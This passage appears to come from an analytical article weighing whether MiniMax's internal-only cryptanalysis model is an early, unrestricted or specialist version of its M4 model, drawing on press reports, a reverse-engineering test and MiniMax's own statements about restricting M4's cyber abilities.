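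The reverse-engineering test strengthens the case. The outlets that covered it describe the model tested as MiniMax's "most intelligent" internal model, and Yicai reports that the company was preparing for a public release. Five days later, MiniMax launched M4, calling it the most intelligent model it had ever trained. The model in the test was very likely M4 in some form.

The same model may also have attacked the cryptographic schemes, but this is less certain. TMTPost presents the reverse-engineering results as a follow-up to the cryptanalysis and attributes them to the "latest internal model", the phrase MiniMax had used for MIM. But it doesn't name MIM, and MiniMax could have produced a newer version in the intervening eight days.

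Li's reported remark that "an M4 model" broke the algorithms is the most direct evidence, though it comes from a summary of a newspaper article, and AIAIAI.FYI labels the story as single-source. The exact wording matters because "an M4 model" might mean M4 itself, an earlier version or a specialist trained from it. Li may also have been describing a later test. If MiniMax ran M4 on the same NIST candidates as part of its safety evaluation, the remark would be accurate but would not be evidence about MIM.

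The main objection to MIM being an early version of M4 is that MiniMax calls it "internal-only" and has kept it internal since M4's launch. MIM could still be an early version, because companies often train many versions of a model and release only one. It could date from before MiniMax reduced M4's cyber abilities, in which case it would be closely related to the Cyber edition and might even be the same model, although CoinLab describes them separately.

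The internal model could also have been **a specialist that MiniMax merged into M4**. That would fit the description "internal-only research model", since MiniMax would have built the specialist to merge into another model rather than to release. Cryptanalysis suits reinforcement learning because a program can score each attempt. If MiniMax had trained the specialist on such problems before the merge, M4 would probably have gained some of its skill, which would explain why the company worried about releasing M4's weights.

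But the opening of M4's launch page doesn't name the 28 domains, so there is no direct evidence that cryptanalysis or security was among them. MiniMax's description of its motives also suggests a general model. In the November post, it calls cryptanalysis "a clean testbed for long-horizon reasoning and scientific discovery in language models", which a company would be more likely to write about testing a general model than about one it had trained specifically to break ciphers. And if MIM was also the subject of the reverse-engineering test, "most intelligent" would be an odd description of a narrowly specialized model.

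"Internal-only research model" most plainly means that MIM was never meant for release and has no connection with M4. CoinLab describes M4 and MIM as two models with different access rules, which fits this reading.

MiniMax probably didn't have the computing power to train a second model of similar size alongside M4. It writes that persistent limits on its computing power make very large models especially hard to train, and that it reached the power limits of several chip platforms while developing M4. It could have trained a smaller second model, but that model would have had to produce these attacks with fewer resources than the company's flagship. The restrictions on M4 are also harder to explain if a different model had the dangerous abilities, unless M4 had developed similar ones independently.

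MIM is therefore most likely an early or unrestricted version of M4, and least likely a wholly separate model. The specialist explanation is harder to rule out because it overlaps with the first. MiniMax could have given an early M4 extra training in mathematics or security and used the result for the attacks. Li could reasonably call that "an M4 model", and MiniMax could reasonably call it an internal research model. How much of MIM's skill came from deliberate preparation would then depend on how much of the extra training involved cryptanalysis.

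A technical report on M4 that listed the 28 domains would help settle this, and so would a direct answer from Li about which model produced the November attacks.

Outsiders would learn much less from testing the public version of M4. It might fail to break Waterfall only because its cyber abilities were reduced, or succeed because it had learned from the attack programs that MiniMax published in November. A better test would give the Cyber edition several schemes that nobody has publicly attacked, under the same rules as CryptanalysisBench. Strong results would show that the M4 line can do this kind of work without help, although they wouldn't prove that MIM belongs to it.
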